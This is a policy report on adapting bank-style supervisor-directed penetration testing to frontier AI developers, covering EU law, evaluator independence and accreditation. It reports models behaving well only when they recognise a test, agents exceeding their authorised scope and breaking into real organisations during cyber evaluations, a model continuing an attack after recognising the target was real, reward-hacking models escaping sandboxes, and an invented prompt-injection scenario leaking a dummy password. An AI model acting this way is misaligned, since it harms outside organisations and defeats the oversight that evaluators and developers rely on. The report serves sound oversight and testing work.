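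For now, American authorities have to investigate or sue to get evidence that a developer won't volunteer. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Legal proceedings can force a company to hand over documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

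Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, without the developer's agreement. The Office may do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has requested are insufficient. It may also do so to investigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

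The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards. The Commission can then request access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

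Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. They must have the relevant expertise, be independent of AI developers and be able to work carefully and objectively. The Act leaves the procedure for selecting them to separate implementing rules. Article 92 doesn't make the developer pay them, so the Commission presumably does. The results go to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets.

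Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act or, if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under CBEST, the supervisor tracks the firm's repair plan, and the Bank of England relies on its wider powers over banks if the firm delays.

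Most outside testing in Europe is likely to happen instead under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers must have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the independent testing if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or that an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, found no suitable evaluator.

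The developer chooses the evaluators and would normally pay for the tests. It must send the AI Office any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why it used no evaluators. The AI Office therefore sees more than the American government does under the accord, but it does not help plan the test.

The exception for developers that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one resembles DORA's exception for banks that can't find qualified testers. It may matter more, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and METR and Apollo already have people inside OpenAI or Anthropic. A developer that posts a public call on unattractive terms might truthfully report that nobody qualified replied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others signed the code. Meta refused, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

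The AI Office also pays METR to advise it on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems, under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. If the Commission later wanted to appoint METR as an independent expert under Article 92, it would have to decide whether free tokens and a desk at Anthropic are compatible with independence.

### Which arrangement comes closest to CBEST

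| Arrangement | Who decides that a test happens | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBEST, for comparison | Supervisor | Bank, from accredited companies | Bank | Bank and supervisor |
| Tests by invitation | Developer | Developer | Varies; METR uses its own funders | Developer, then the public in part |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's own funders, apart from facilities | Public, with narrow redactions |
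| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Public in part; a board committee in full |
| UK and US state institutes | Developer and institute agree | Institute uses its own staff | Taxpayers | Both sides, then the public in part |
| White House accord | Developer, under a voluntary pledge | Developer | Presumably the developer | Developer, whose board committee reviews compliance |
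| SB 813 as introduced | Developer | Developer, from bodies the state designates | Presumably the developer | Certifying body and developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | State law, every year from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | At least the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, under the code | Developer | Normally the developer | Developer and AI Office |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | European Commission |

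Article 92 of the EU AI Act comes closest to having a supervisor direct private testers. The Commission can order an evaluation, appoint outside experts to do it and act on what they find. The experts don't depend on the developer for their fee, whereas the Bank of England leaves banks to choose and pay their own testers.

Article 92 doesn't set up a regular programme of tests. DORA requires tests every three years whether or not anyone suspects a problem, but the Commission needs one of the Article's two grounds before it can begin. The power to evaluate a model is also narrower than the power to test a company. A CBEST team learns whether a bank's staff notice an intruder, but experts who query a model through an online interface won't learn whether the developer's staff would notice an agent misbehaving. Source code would help them, but Article 92 doesn't provide for months inside the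 company, such as METR has at Anthropic. The Act also applies mainly to models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover models they use only internally, such as those OpenAI won't let Transluce write about.

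## How a supervisor-directed test of an AI developer would work

No supervisor runs a scheme like CBEST for AI developers, and nobody seems to have proposed a "CBEST for AI" by that name. The nearest mention is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that private auditors with deep access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. It lists CBEST and TIBER-EU among the standards for penetration testing. Drawing on such testing, it argues that audits of security and misuse should include real attempts to get past a developer's defences, because an attacker can combine small weaknesses that a checklist treats separately.

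*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a scheme closer to CBEST. It concerns backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves somebody's interests. The US government would fund periodic attacks on the AI systems of frontier companies. Intelligence agencies would try to reach training data, computing clusters and development systems, and specialised security companies would try to subvert or sabotage the models. The government would direct the attackers, but companies would take part voluntarily.

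In Britain, Harriet Rees, chief information officer of Starling Bank, has proposed independent testing of the AI models that banks use, according to FStech's *UK weighs standardised testing regime for bank AI models*. She pointed out that each bank now relies on its own checks, with no shared benchmark. Her proposal would assess a product that banks buy rather than attack the company that makes it.

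### What replaces each part of the bank scheme

| Part of a bank test | Equivalent for an AI developer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Important business service | A hazard, such as help with cyber attacks | Useful and harmful abilities overlap |
| Intelligence on attackers | Evidence on misuse and on models misbehaving | The record is short |
| Live systems | Products on sale and models in use inside the company | A mistake may harm outsiders |
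| Flag | A harmless stand-in for a harmful result | The model may notice that it is a stand-in |
| Leg-up | A version of the model without safeguards | The version is dangerous if it leaks |
| Defenders who don't know | Staff who watch for misuse, and the model | The model may recognise the test |
| Repair plan | Changes to safeguards, permissions or release dates | Each new model may need a fresh check |
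| Three-year cycle | Tests that a new model or an incident triggers | Testers have much less time |

A test of an AI developer would be organised around hazards rather than services, because a bank harms the public mainly when its services fail, whereas an AI developer can cause harm while its products are working. Some developers' safety frameworks already sort cyber hazards into deliberate misuse and unintended harm from a model's abilities, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Brundage and colleagues add theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. A simulated attack can examine misuse, misbehaviour and theft, but not whether people are becoming addicted to a chatbot, which would take months of studying users.

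The overlap between useful and harmful abilities affects the choice of flags. The Frontier Model Forum points out that attackers and defenders both need to find weaknesses in software, and that an advanced ability today may be a routine defensive tool later. Because finding a weakness isn't necessarily wrong, a better flag would be a completed break-in to a dummy company that the testers own.

A bank's intelligence provider can draw on decades of evidence on fraud and intrusion. The evidence on AI misuse is newer, though some of it is detailed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. There is less evidence of models misbehaving on their own outside experiments, and the break-in at Hugging Face is probably the clearest case.

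IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* recommends that developers borrow the threat-based approach from cybersecurity and describe attackers' methods using both real events and what research suggests is possible. Because of this reliance on research, an AI test might need two speculative scenarios out of three, whereas DORA allows only one. The developer could then object that the supervisor's scenarios were unrealistic. A reasonable rule would require every speculative scenario to cite an experiment in which a model did what the scenario describes.

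The live systems would include models that the company uses internally, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, an auditor might judge a whole product by testing the model alone, although customers use the model with filters, permission settings and staff who watch for abuse, any of which may fail or may catch the model's mistakes.

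Testers also need access to versions of the model with safeguards removed. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful ones. If testers use only the public version and it refuses a task, they can't tell whether it could do the task without its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had helpful-only versions when it tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

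In a bank test, the testers usually get a leg-up after they get stuck. In an AI test, they should have the unprotected version of the model from the start, so that they can measure how much damage would follow if somebody got past the safeguards. They use the public version to measure how hard the safeguards are to get past. The unprotected result matters most for an open-weight model, because its users can strip out the safeguards themselves.

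This kind of access creates a risk that someone could steal the unprotected model from the testers. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, includes a matrix relating access to risk. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality terms. The simplest precaution for the unprotected model would be for the testers to use it on the developer's computers without ever holding a copy.

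### A model that may recognise the test

An AI developer could hide a test from the staff who watch for misuse, as banks do. The new problem is that the model may recognise the test from what the testers give it to read.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise that they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The benchmark gives models transcripts from the safety tests in developers' system cards, mixed with transcripts of ordinary use, and measures how reliably they tell the two apart. It also shows which tests are easiest to recognise.

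The same researchers found two sources of error in earlier measurements:

- The choice of model that produced the transcripts of ordinary use accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, and could change which models ranked as most aware.
- A question that brought out one model's awareness very well could do little better than guessing with another model.

A low score may therefore mean that the researchers asked the wrong question. Evaluation awareness may not be a single quantity, either. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of open models by Nayan, Kumar and colleagues titled *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. A supervisor shouldn't accept a developer's claim that its model "recognises 10% of tests" without asking which tests, and how the developer questioned the model.

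If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour proves little. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), a researcher named Chan says it is difficult to work out how a model that knows it is being watched would act when it isn't.

Bad behaviour in a test can also be misleading. The UK's AI Security Institute told models to imagine that they were experts in a capture-the-flag hacking contest and to compromise three connected networks. The models went beyond their authorised scope. Bruce Schneier, a security researcher at Harvard, agreed, but said the AI "didn't actually break any explicit prohibitions" (Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). A model that has been told it is in a contest may treat everything within reach as part of the game. It might be more careful in a customer's network,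 but a customer could give it much the same instructions.

Test managers can reduce the problem of models recognising tests. They can require testers to measure how easily the model can identify each scenario as a test and rewrite the obvious ones. They can base scenarios on the developer's real work, if customers' privacy allows it. They can also ask testers to count how often the model's written reasoning mentions a test, although a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

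Testers with access to the model's internal workings could also try to suppress its evaluation awareness. A paper by Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, is about probing and steering this awareness. If the model began to misbehave once its awareness was suppressed, that would be important evidence, but the alteration itself might have caused the misbehaviour.

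### An invented test of a coding agent

In this invented example, a company called Wexcombe AI sells a coding agent, Joiner, which reads a customer's programs, writes changes and runs them. Wexcombe's own engineers use a newer version that customers can't buy yet. The supervisor has the power to order a test and delay a release.

The supervisor names two hazards. Criminals might use Joiner to break into other organisations, and Joiner might exceed the limits its users set. Wexcombe proposes a scope covering the systems that control these hazards: the filters that screen requests, the permissions that limit what Joiner can reach, and the team that watches for odd behaviour. A board member signs the scope. It excludes theft of the model, because thieves would attack Wexcombe much as they would attack a bank, and an ordinary threat-led test can cover that.

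Wexcombe's control team consists of its security chief, the engineer in charge of Joiner's permissions and the board member. The evidence provider, which has the same role as the intelligence provider in a bank test, writes three scenarios.

| Scenario | Flag | Help for the testers |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals split an attack into many innocent-looking requests | Joiner completes a break-in to a dummy company | A version of Joiner that doesn't refuse |
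| An outsider hides instructions in a file that Joiner reads while working for a customer | Joiner sends out a dummy password | The testers put the file in the customer's project |
| The newer version meets an obstacle during a long task at Wexcombe | Joiner uses an account that nobody assigned to it | The testers choose the task and the obstacle |

Only the third scenario lacks a human attacker. The provider bases it on the Hugging Face break-in and on published experiments.

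In CBEST only the firm can halt the attack. An agent that escapes its limits may damage a stranger's systems, so Wexcombe's control team, the testers' manager and the supervisor's test manager can each stop this test. They agree on four stop rules:

- The test stops if Joiner contacts any real organisation outside Wexcombe, and the control team tells that organisation the same day.
- The test stops if nobody is available to watch Joiner and cut it off.
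- The testers stop and tell the supervisor at once if Joiner produces something more dangerous than the plan foresaw.
- The testers delete the dummy accounts and files when they finish, and the control team checks that they have done so.

Joiner needs rules as well. Following Schneier's point about explicit prohibitions, the test manager asks for two versions of the third scenario. Joiner's instructions forbid the use of other accounts in half of the runs, to test whether it obeys, and don't mention the subject in the other half, to test what it does when nobody has thought to forbid something. In both versions the testers also block Joiner's route to the internet, because it could break a written rule.

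The testers spend three weeks on the first scenario with ordinary customer accounts and never achieve a complete break-in. The version of the model that doesn't refuse achieves one in 6 of 20 attempts. Wexcombe's safeguards therefore hinder attackers, but anyone who got round them would have a model that can carry out a complete break-in.

In the second scenario, Joiner sends out the dummy password on the testers' ninth try. Wexcombe's monitoring software raises an alert within ten minutes, on a Saturday, and nobody reads it until Monday.

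The testers run the third scenario 200 times, and Joiner uses the unassigned account in four of them. Bank testers can't repeat an attack this way, because defenders who have seen it once will be ready for it the second time, but testers can restart Joiner with no memory of the previous run. The drawback is that the testers get only an estimate of how often Joiner does this. Four in 200 is 2%, but the true rate for that scenario could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%.

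In 30 other runs, Joiner writes in its reasoning that this might be a test, and it behaves well in all 30. The testers report the rate of bad behavior with and without those runs. Leaving them out raises it slightly, to 4 in 170, or 2.4%.

The testers send their report to Wexcombe and the supervisor. It describes how the hidden instructions worked, and the same trick might work on other companies' agents. *AI Integrity* recommends classifying the results of such exercises and sharing anonymised lessons among the companies. The supervisor reads the full method at Wexcombe's office and warns other developers about the weakness without naming Wexcombe.

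Under its repair plan, Wexcombe will arrange weekend cover for alerts within two weeks, restrict Joiner's access to accounts within a month, and train Joiner not to use accounts that nobody assigned to it. The supervisor accepts the training only as an addition to the restrictions, because training might teach Joiner to behave well only when a situation looks like a test, while the restrictions block access regardless of what Joiner has learned.

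Customers won't get the newer version until the testers have repeated the third scenario. The supervisor asks for more than 200 runs this time, because even if nothing goes wrong in 200 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by a common rule of thumb that divides three by the number of runs. If nothing went wrong in 3,000 runs, that upper limit would fall to 0.1%. These figures apply only to the situations the testers invented, and Joiner will also be used in others.

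### How often to test

The Wexcombe test is useful only if it ends while the newer version is still the latest. A CBEST test takes an estimated 34 weeks. One begun on 5 January 2026 would have ended on 31 August, three days before OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra, so its report would have described an older model.

Other gaps in 2026 were shorter. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June, about three months after METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March. A three-year cycle is about twelve times as long.

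Abilities also grow between releases. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, the difficulty of the cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every eight months in November 2025, and the pace had increased by February 2026 (CSO Online, *AI cyberattackers are getting better faster*, 2026). The table shows the effect of doubling every eight months and, as an assumed faster case, every four months.

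| Doubling time | Growth during a 34-week test | Growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | Almost twofold | About 23-fold |
| Four months | Almost fourfold | About 500-fold |

The three-year figures aren't forecasts, because a trend measured over a few months may not last. But even at the slower rate, a result from the start of a DORA-style cycle would have little bearing on the models in use at its end.

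The tests also go out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models now reach top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. A supervisor that reused one set of scenarios for three years would end up with perfect scores that gave it no information.

Much of a CBEST test doesn't depend on the latest version of the system, however. Its first two phases, on scope, contracts and intelligence, take about 16 of the 34 weeks. Wexcombe's supervisor could do that work once a year and keep it up to date, so that a new model would trigger only the remaining steps:

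- one week to adjust the scenarios
- four weeks of attack
- one week to replay the attack and write the report
- two weeks for urgent repairs and repeat runs.

An eight-week test would fit between two releases three months apart. However, its four-week attack would be a third of DORA's minimum and would miss some of what a slow, careful attacker could find. Repeated runs partly make up for this when the danger is the model's own behaviour, but they help less against a criminal who needs months to learn how Wexcombe's staff respond.

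Public release is a poor trigger for a test, because Joiner's newer version was already working inside Wexcombe. The supervisor could instead time the test from when a model gets access to the company's own systems. It is less certain that existing law could support this. According to Euronews (2026), the European Commission says its AI Office will work with specialised evaluators to assess models before they reach the EU market, but technology companies dispute whether the rules apply that early.

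A developer could also avoid a trigger by calling a new model a minor update, so the supervisor would need several triggers based on events that are hard to relabel, such as a large increase in training, new permissions for an agent, a jump in measured ability or a serious incident.

Tests that follow a trigger would still leave untested periods between them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture; reviews after major releases or incidents; and continuous automated monitoring of fast-changing systems. Each finding would come with a list of its assumptions and would lapse automatically when one stopped being true.

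For Joiner, the finding about ordinary customer accounts would lapse when Wexcombe changed the filters or the model behind them. This would improve on DORA's attestation, which doesn't include the conditions that would make the result obsolete. Automated monitoring can't replace the testers, because it is good at detecting that a filter has stopped working but poor at finding new ways around one that still works.

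### State testers, directed testers or a market

In the Wexcombe example, private testers work under a supervisor's direction, as in CBEST. Other writers would give more of the work to the state or to a competitive market.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case for state testers. It compares nine auditing regimes, most of them American, including those for aircraft certification, nuclear cybersecurity, company accounts and radio equipment. Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the potential harm to outsiders was large, the risks were uncertain, claims were costly to check and the information was sensitive. In aviation, officials are heavily involved at every step. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials assess the auditors.

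They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests of critical risks that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public oversight, private companies could handle most audits of management and security, along with tests that only involve sending a model questions and reading its answers. The study shows how governments usually divide such work and gives reasons for the pattern, but it doesn't show that this division is best, because the researchers didn't measure how well any of the nine regimes worked.

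*AI Integrity* divides the work almost the opposite way. It would have intelligence agencies attack the company's infrastructure and private specialists attack the models. Stein and colleagues assign work according to how sensitive the information is, while *AI Integrity* matches attackers to targets they already know how to attack. Both considerations apply to Joiner, because the version that doesn't refuse is the most sensitive thing in the test, and the people best able to use it may work for private companies.

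State testers have the advantage of not depending on the developer for fees or future contracts, and they may also know things that private testers can't. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, national institutes have access to national security information that developers lack. In the Wexcombe test, such information might show which criminal groups were already trying to use coding agents.

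The usual objection is that governments can't hire enough skilled people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or EU may need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people for a single threat. Their estimate is rough, since scaling three of their more critical regimes to the size of the AI industry gave figures from 100 to 2,000.

A different calculation also puts the number of testers in the hundreds. If ten developers each triggered three eight-week tests a year, that would make 240 weeks of testing. With teams working 40 weeks a year, about six tests would be under way at any time. If each test needed a dozen people for each of three hazards, the supervisor would need about 216 testers. The EU's AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

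Europe is trying to build up its own testing. TNW reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both models in September 2026. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority but, unlike Britain, has not built a testing body that companies and security agencies trust. A supervisor would need both the authority and the testing body.

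A supervisor needs fewer officials to direct private testers than to run the tests itself. Brundage and colleagues say that private auditors can also pay higher salaries and expand faster than government agencies. They also think that spreading authority among auditors makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Such investigations are a serious concern when the same government may be buying a developer's models, suing the company or praising its rivals.

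Boeing's case shows the danger of delegating too much. American regulators had let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from managers. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. One conclusion drawn from the case is that a regulator without its own technical expertise may become a "rubber stamp".

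Defenders of directed testing can reply that CBEST testers, unlike Boeing's staff, don't work for the firm under examination, and that the supervisor approves the scenarios. But the supervisor must be able to tell a good scenario from a bad one. That is harder for Joiner than for a payment hub, because supervisors have watched banks for centuries and coding agents for only a few years. Boeing's case probably shows that a supervisor that directs private testers should still run some tests with its own staff, so that it stays able to judge them well.

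*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a larger role for private companies. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private companies to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of a licensed company, but could choose which one and switch. These private regulators could write rules, monitor developers and collect fines. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to attract investment into better methods of supervision, which governments are unlikely to develop themselves.

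In a worked example about biological weapons, the government sets a date by which each developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts grants the licences to companies whose tests justify "high confidence" that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts reassess the companies often and make the criteria more precise as they learn.

This has advantages in a fast-moving field, because a company that found a quicker way to test Joiner would win customers, whereas a CBEST-style scheme might take years to revise its guide. One company could also hold licences in several countries, which might reduce the differences between national standards that CEPA worries about.

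Hadfield and Clark intend the private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, with the licence guaranteeing quality. The licence can only do that if the government can measure outcomes. The government can count accidents involving self-driving cars, but it has to prevent biological attacks before there are any to count. In Hadfield and Clark's example, the experts therefore have to judge the testers' methods, so the government still needs the technical skill that the market was meant to supply.

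Without that skill, competition would probably reward leniency, as it did in Gujarat. The market would also be small. If ten developers shared three licensed companies, each company would have three or four clients, and offending one would put about a third of its income at risk.

Hadfield and Clark include safeguards against this. Governments could suspend or revoke private regulators' licences, limit each regulator's market share, and test their work by staging attacks. Staged attacks would be the most useful of these for AI, since officials could try to break through the safeguards of a model that a licensed regulator had just approved. But the attackers would again be state testers. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would choose its own regulator under their proposal. His argument should be judged on its merits, but the freedom to switch regulators benefits developers more than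 anyone else.

For the Wexcombe test, the best arrangement would probably combine the first two approaches. A few state testers would handle the version that doesn't refuse, where the secrets are most dangerous and the work takes days. Private testers, directed by the test manager, would spend the four weeks on customer accounts and the newer version's behaviour. The state testers would then repeat some of the private team's runs, as Gujarat's engineers remeasured a fifth of the readings. Companies could compete to do routine checks, such as running standard question sets after every small update, because officials can easily repeat these and catch a company that got them wrong.

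## Whether testers of AI systems can be accredited

A supervisor that sent private testers to attack Wexcombe's coding agent would need a way to tell good testers from bad ones. The Bank of England uses CREST's accreditation for this. Accreditation would also have to prevent accidents like those that several outsourced tests of AI models caused in 2026.

### Tests that reached real organisations

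Irregular, an Israeli startup formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well unreleased AI models can hack. Developers switch off some of the models' safeguards for these tests. The models attack a simulated company to find a hidden piece of information, an exercise called capture the flag. From April 2026, some models also attacked real organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found six runs in which its Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Neither Irregular nor the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed.

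Irregular had built the simulated companies on machines connected to the internet, but Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular. In one scenario, the invented company also shared its name with a real website. Irregular usually checks such names but missed this one, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

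Three other developers reported accidents in Irregular's tests.

| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three models entered the systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A model entered a real website that shared the target's name |
| Meta | By 7 August | A model broke into an outside organisation's service |
| Google | 18 September | A Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May |

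Irregular attributes all four disclosures to one issue in one scenario. That can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's three incidents involved three different scenarios. Their common factor was the open internet connection.

Constantin (2026) concludes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that this was mainly a failure to manage a supplier, rather than four developers separately losing control of their models. That is largely right, but the models' behaviour mattered too. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, whereas a newer internal model stopped by itself. Google said that Gemini had also stopped each time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two faults in the company's models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were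 willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic says both companies could have prevented the accidents by checking the connection beforehand and watching the tests as they ran. It decided to handle the repairs as if it alone were responsible. No outside body has published a finding on how to divide the blame, though Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review by METR.

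Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an accident in July, during the hacking contest that Schneier commented on. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The institute noticed unusual data transfers three days after the evaluation began and contained the activity within about an hour.

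### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Run the test in a sealed environment, without internet access by default, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for ways out of the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
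- Confirm that the task is solvable, because a model facing an impossible task may look for a solution somewhere it shouldn't.
- Tell the model what is in and out of bounds.
- Monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and changes to evaluation design. AISI was able to resume most of its work by 1 October.

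Irregular disabled the affected scenario. It also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular promised a white paper on best practice but gave no publication date, according to The Record. A critic named Woodward told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader", since Irregular gave no dates for the repairs and did not name the people responsible for them.

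### Whether evaluators agree on a method

Accreditation needs an agreed method, a way to examine testers on it, enough independent candidates and a penalty for bad work. Bank testing had versions of all four when CBEST began, because companies had been selling penetration tests for years and CREST was already examining testers.

The most developed AI standards concern management. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. An auditor who met it could check whether Wexcombe had assigned responsibility for each risk and kept proper records, but might not know how to make its agent misbehave. Evaluators can also earn certificates for their own security. METR (2026) mentions its certification under SOC 2 Type I, an American scheme that examines how an organisation protects data. This reassures a developer that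 lends METR a secret model, but it doesn't cover the quality of METR's evaluations.

An evaluation's results depend heavily on how much testing is done. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and one who ran 30,000 would have a 95% chance. Both evaluators might be competent, but the first would probably report no incidents.

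Evaluators also disagree about whether models should have internet access during tests. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. AISI also chose to allow it in July, whereas Anthropic now wants it turned off unless there is a special reason. A model that can't download tools may look less dangerous than it is, so results from tests with and without internet access aren't comparable.

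Even one sentence in the instructions may affect how a model behaves. Testers had told Claude that there was no internet access, which may have led it to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet", which is still a clear order if the connection is open by mistake. In August Anthropic was still rerunning the models with altered environments to learn what had influenced them. An examiner can't yet mark one set-up as correct, because the leading evaluators are still learning how each choice affects a model's behaviour.

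Official guidance is at an early stage. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it doesn't seek to impose requirements on developers. In the same month, three American agencies, including the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, published ten voluntary practices for accidents during training and evaluation. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include restricting what agents can reach, rehearsing the response to an accident and using independent external auditors. The practices should help an evaluator contain a model, but they don't settle how hard the evaluator should try to bring out a dangerous ability.

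In July, the US standards institute, NIST, launched a testbed that is a more direct attempt to make results comparable. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says that the testbed evaluates models on withheld data, presumably so that developers can't train their models on the questions. If several evaluators had to use the same hidden tests, an accreditation body could at least see whether they got similar results.

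### What an examination could contain

In CREST's practical exam, the examiners built the network, so they know the way into it. An exam for AI evaluators would need a model whose faults the examiners already know.

Anthropic has made something similar for research by training a model in 80 real training environments where models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack simulated outside companies. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same simulations.

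An examiner could give candidates a week with two models, one with a fault deliberately trained into it and one ordinary, without telling them which was which. Candidates would earn marks for identifying the altered model, describing its fault and stating how sure they were. The exam would have limits, because a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. The examiners would also need new models regularly, since candidates would share what they had learned about the old ones, as some of CREST's candidates did.

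Containment would be much easier to examine. Examiners could build a test environment with six mistakes in it, including an open internet connection and a target named after a real company, and ask candidates to find them before starting a test. This would work even while evaluators disagree about how to measure a model's abilities.

### How many independent candidates there are

Eight private organisations stand out in the announcements and press coverage of 2026 as outside testers of frontier models or their safeguards: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio, Irregular, Accenture's Faculty and Gray Swan. Including less prominent ones, a reasonable guess is that 10 to 20 worldwide could do a demanding test. Government bodies such as AISI do their own testing, so a supervisor couldn't hire them as it would a company.

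Each of the eight has some tie to the developers. Irregular describes developers as its customers, and even the nonprofits that refuse developers' fees rely on developers for access to models. People also move between developers and testers. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such ties are hard to avoid because few people learn to test frontier models without having worked with them, and developers own the best ones.

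An accreditation rule would have to distinguish between kinds of ties to AI developers, because excluding every evaluator with a tie would leave nobody to accredit. Evaluators can hardly do without free access to a system while they test it. A joint business group, like the one Accenture has with Anthropic, could earn an evaluator far more than any evaluation and would be a good reason to refuse it accreditation for tests of Anthropic's systems.

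As with bank testers, a shortage of companies also makes it hard to exclude one that does bad work. Irregular was testing models for four of the largest developers at once, so suspending it in August would have disrupted evaluations at all four. An accreditation body would be under strong pressure to instead accept a plan to fix the problems.

### California's register of AI auditors

California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. SB 813, which he signed the same day, adds a voluntary state credential.

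A covered audit is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The definition would probably include an audit of whether Wexcombe follows the safety framework that California requires large developers to publish. It probably wouldn't include Irregular's tests, which measured what models could do.

| | CREST's accreditation for CBEST | California's register |
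|---|---|---|
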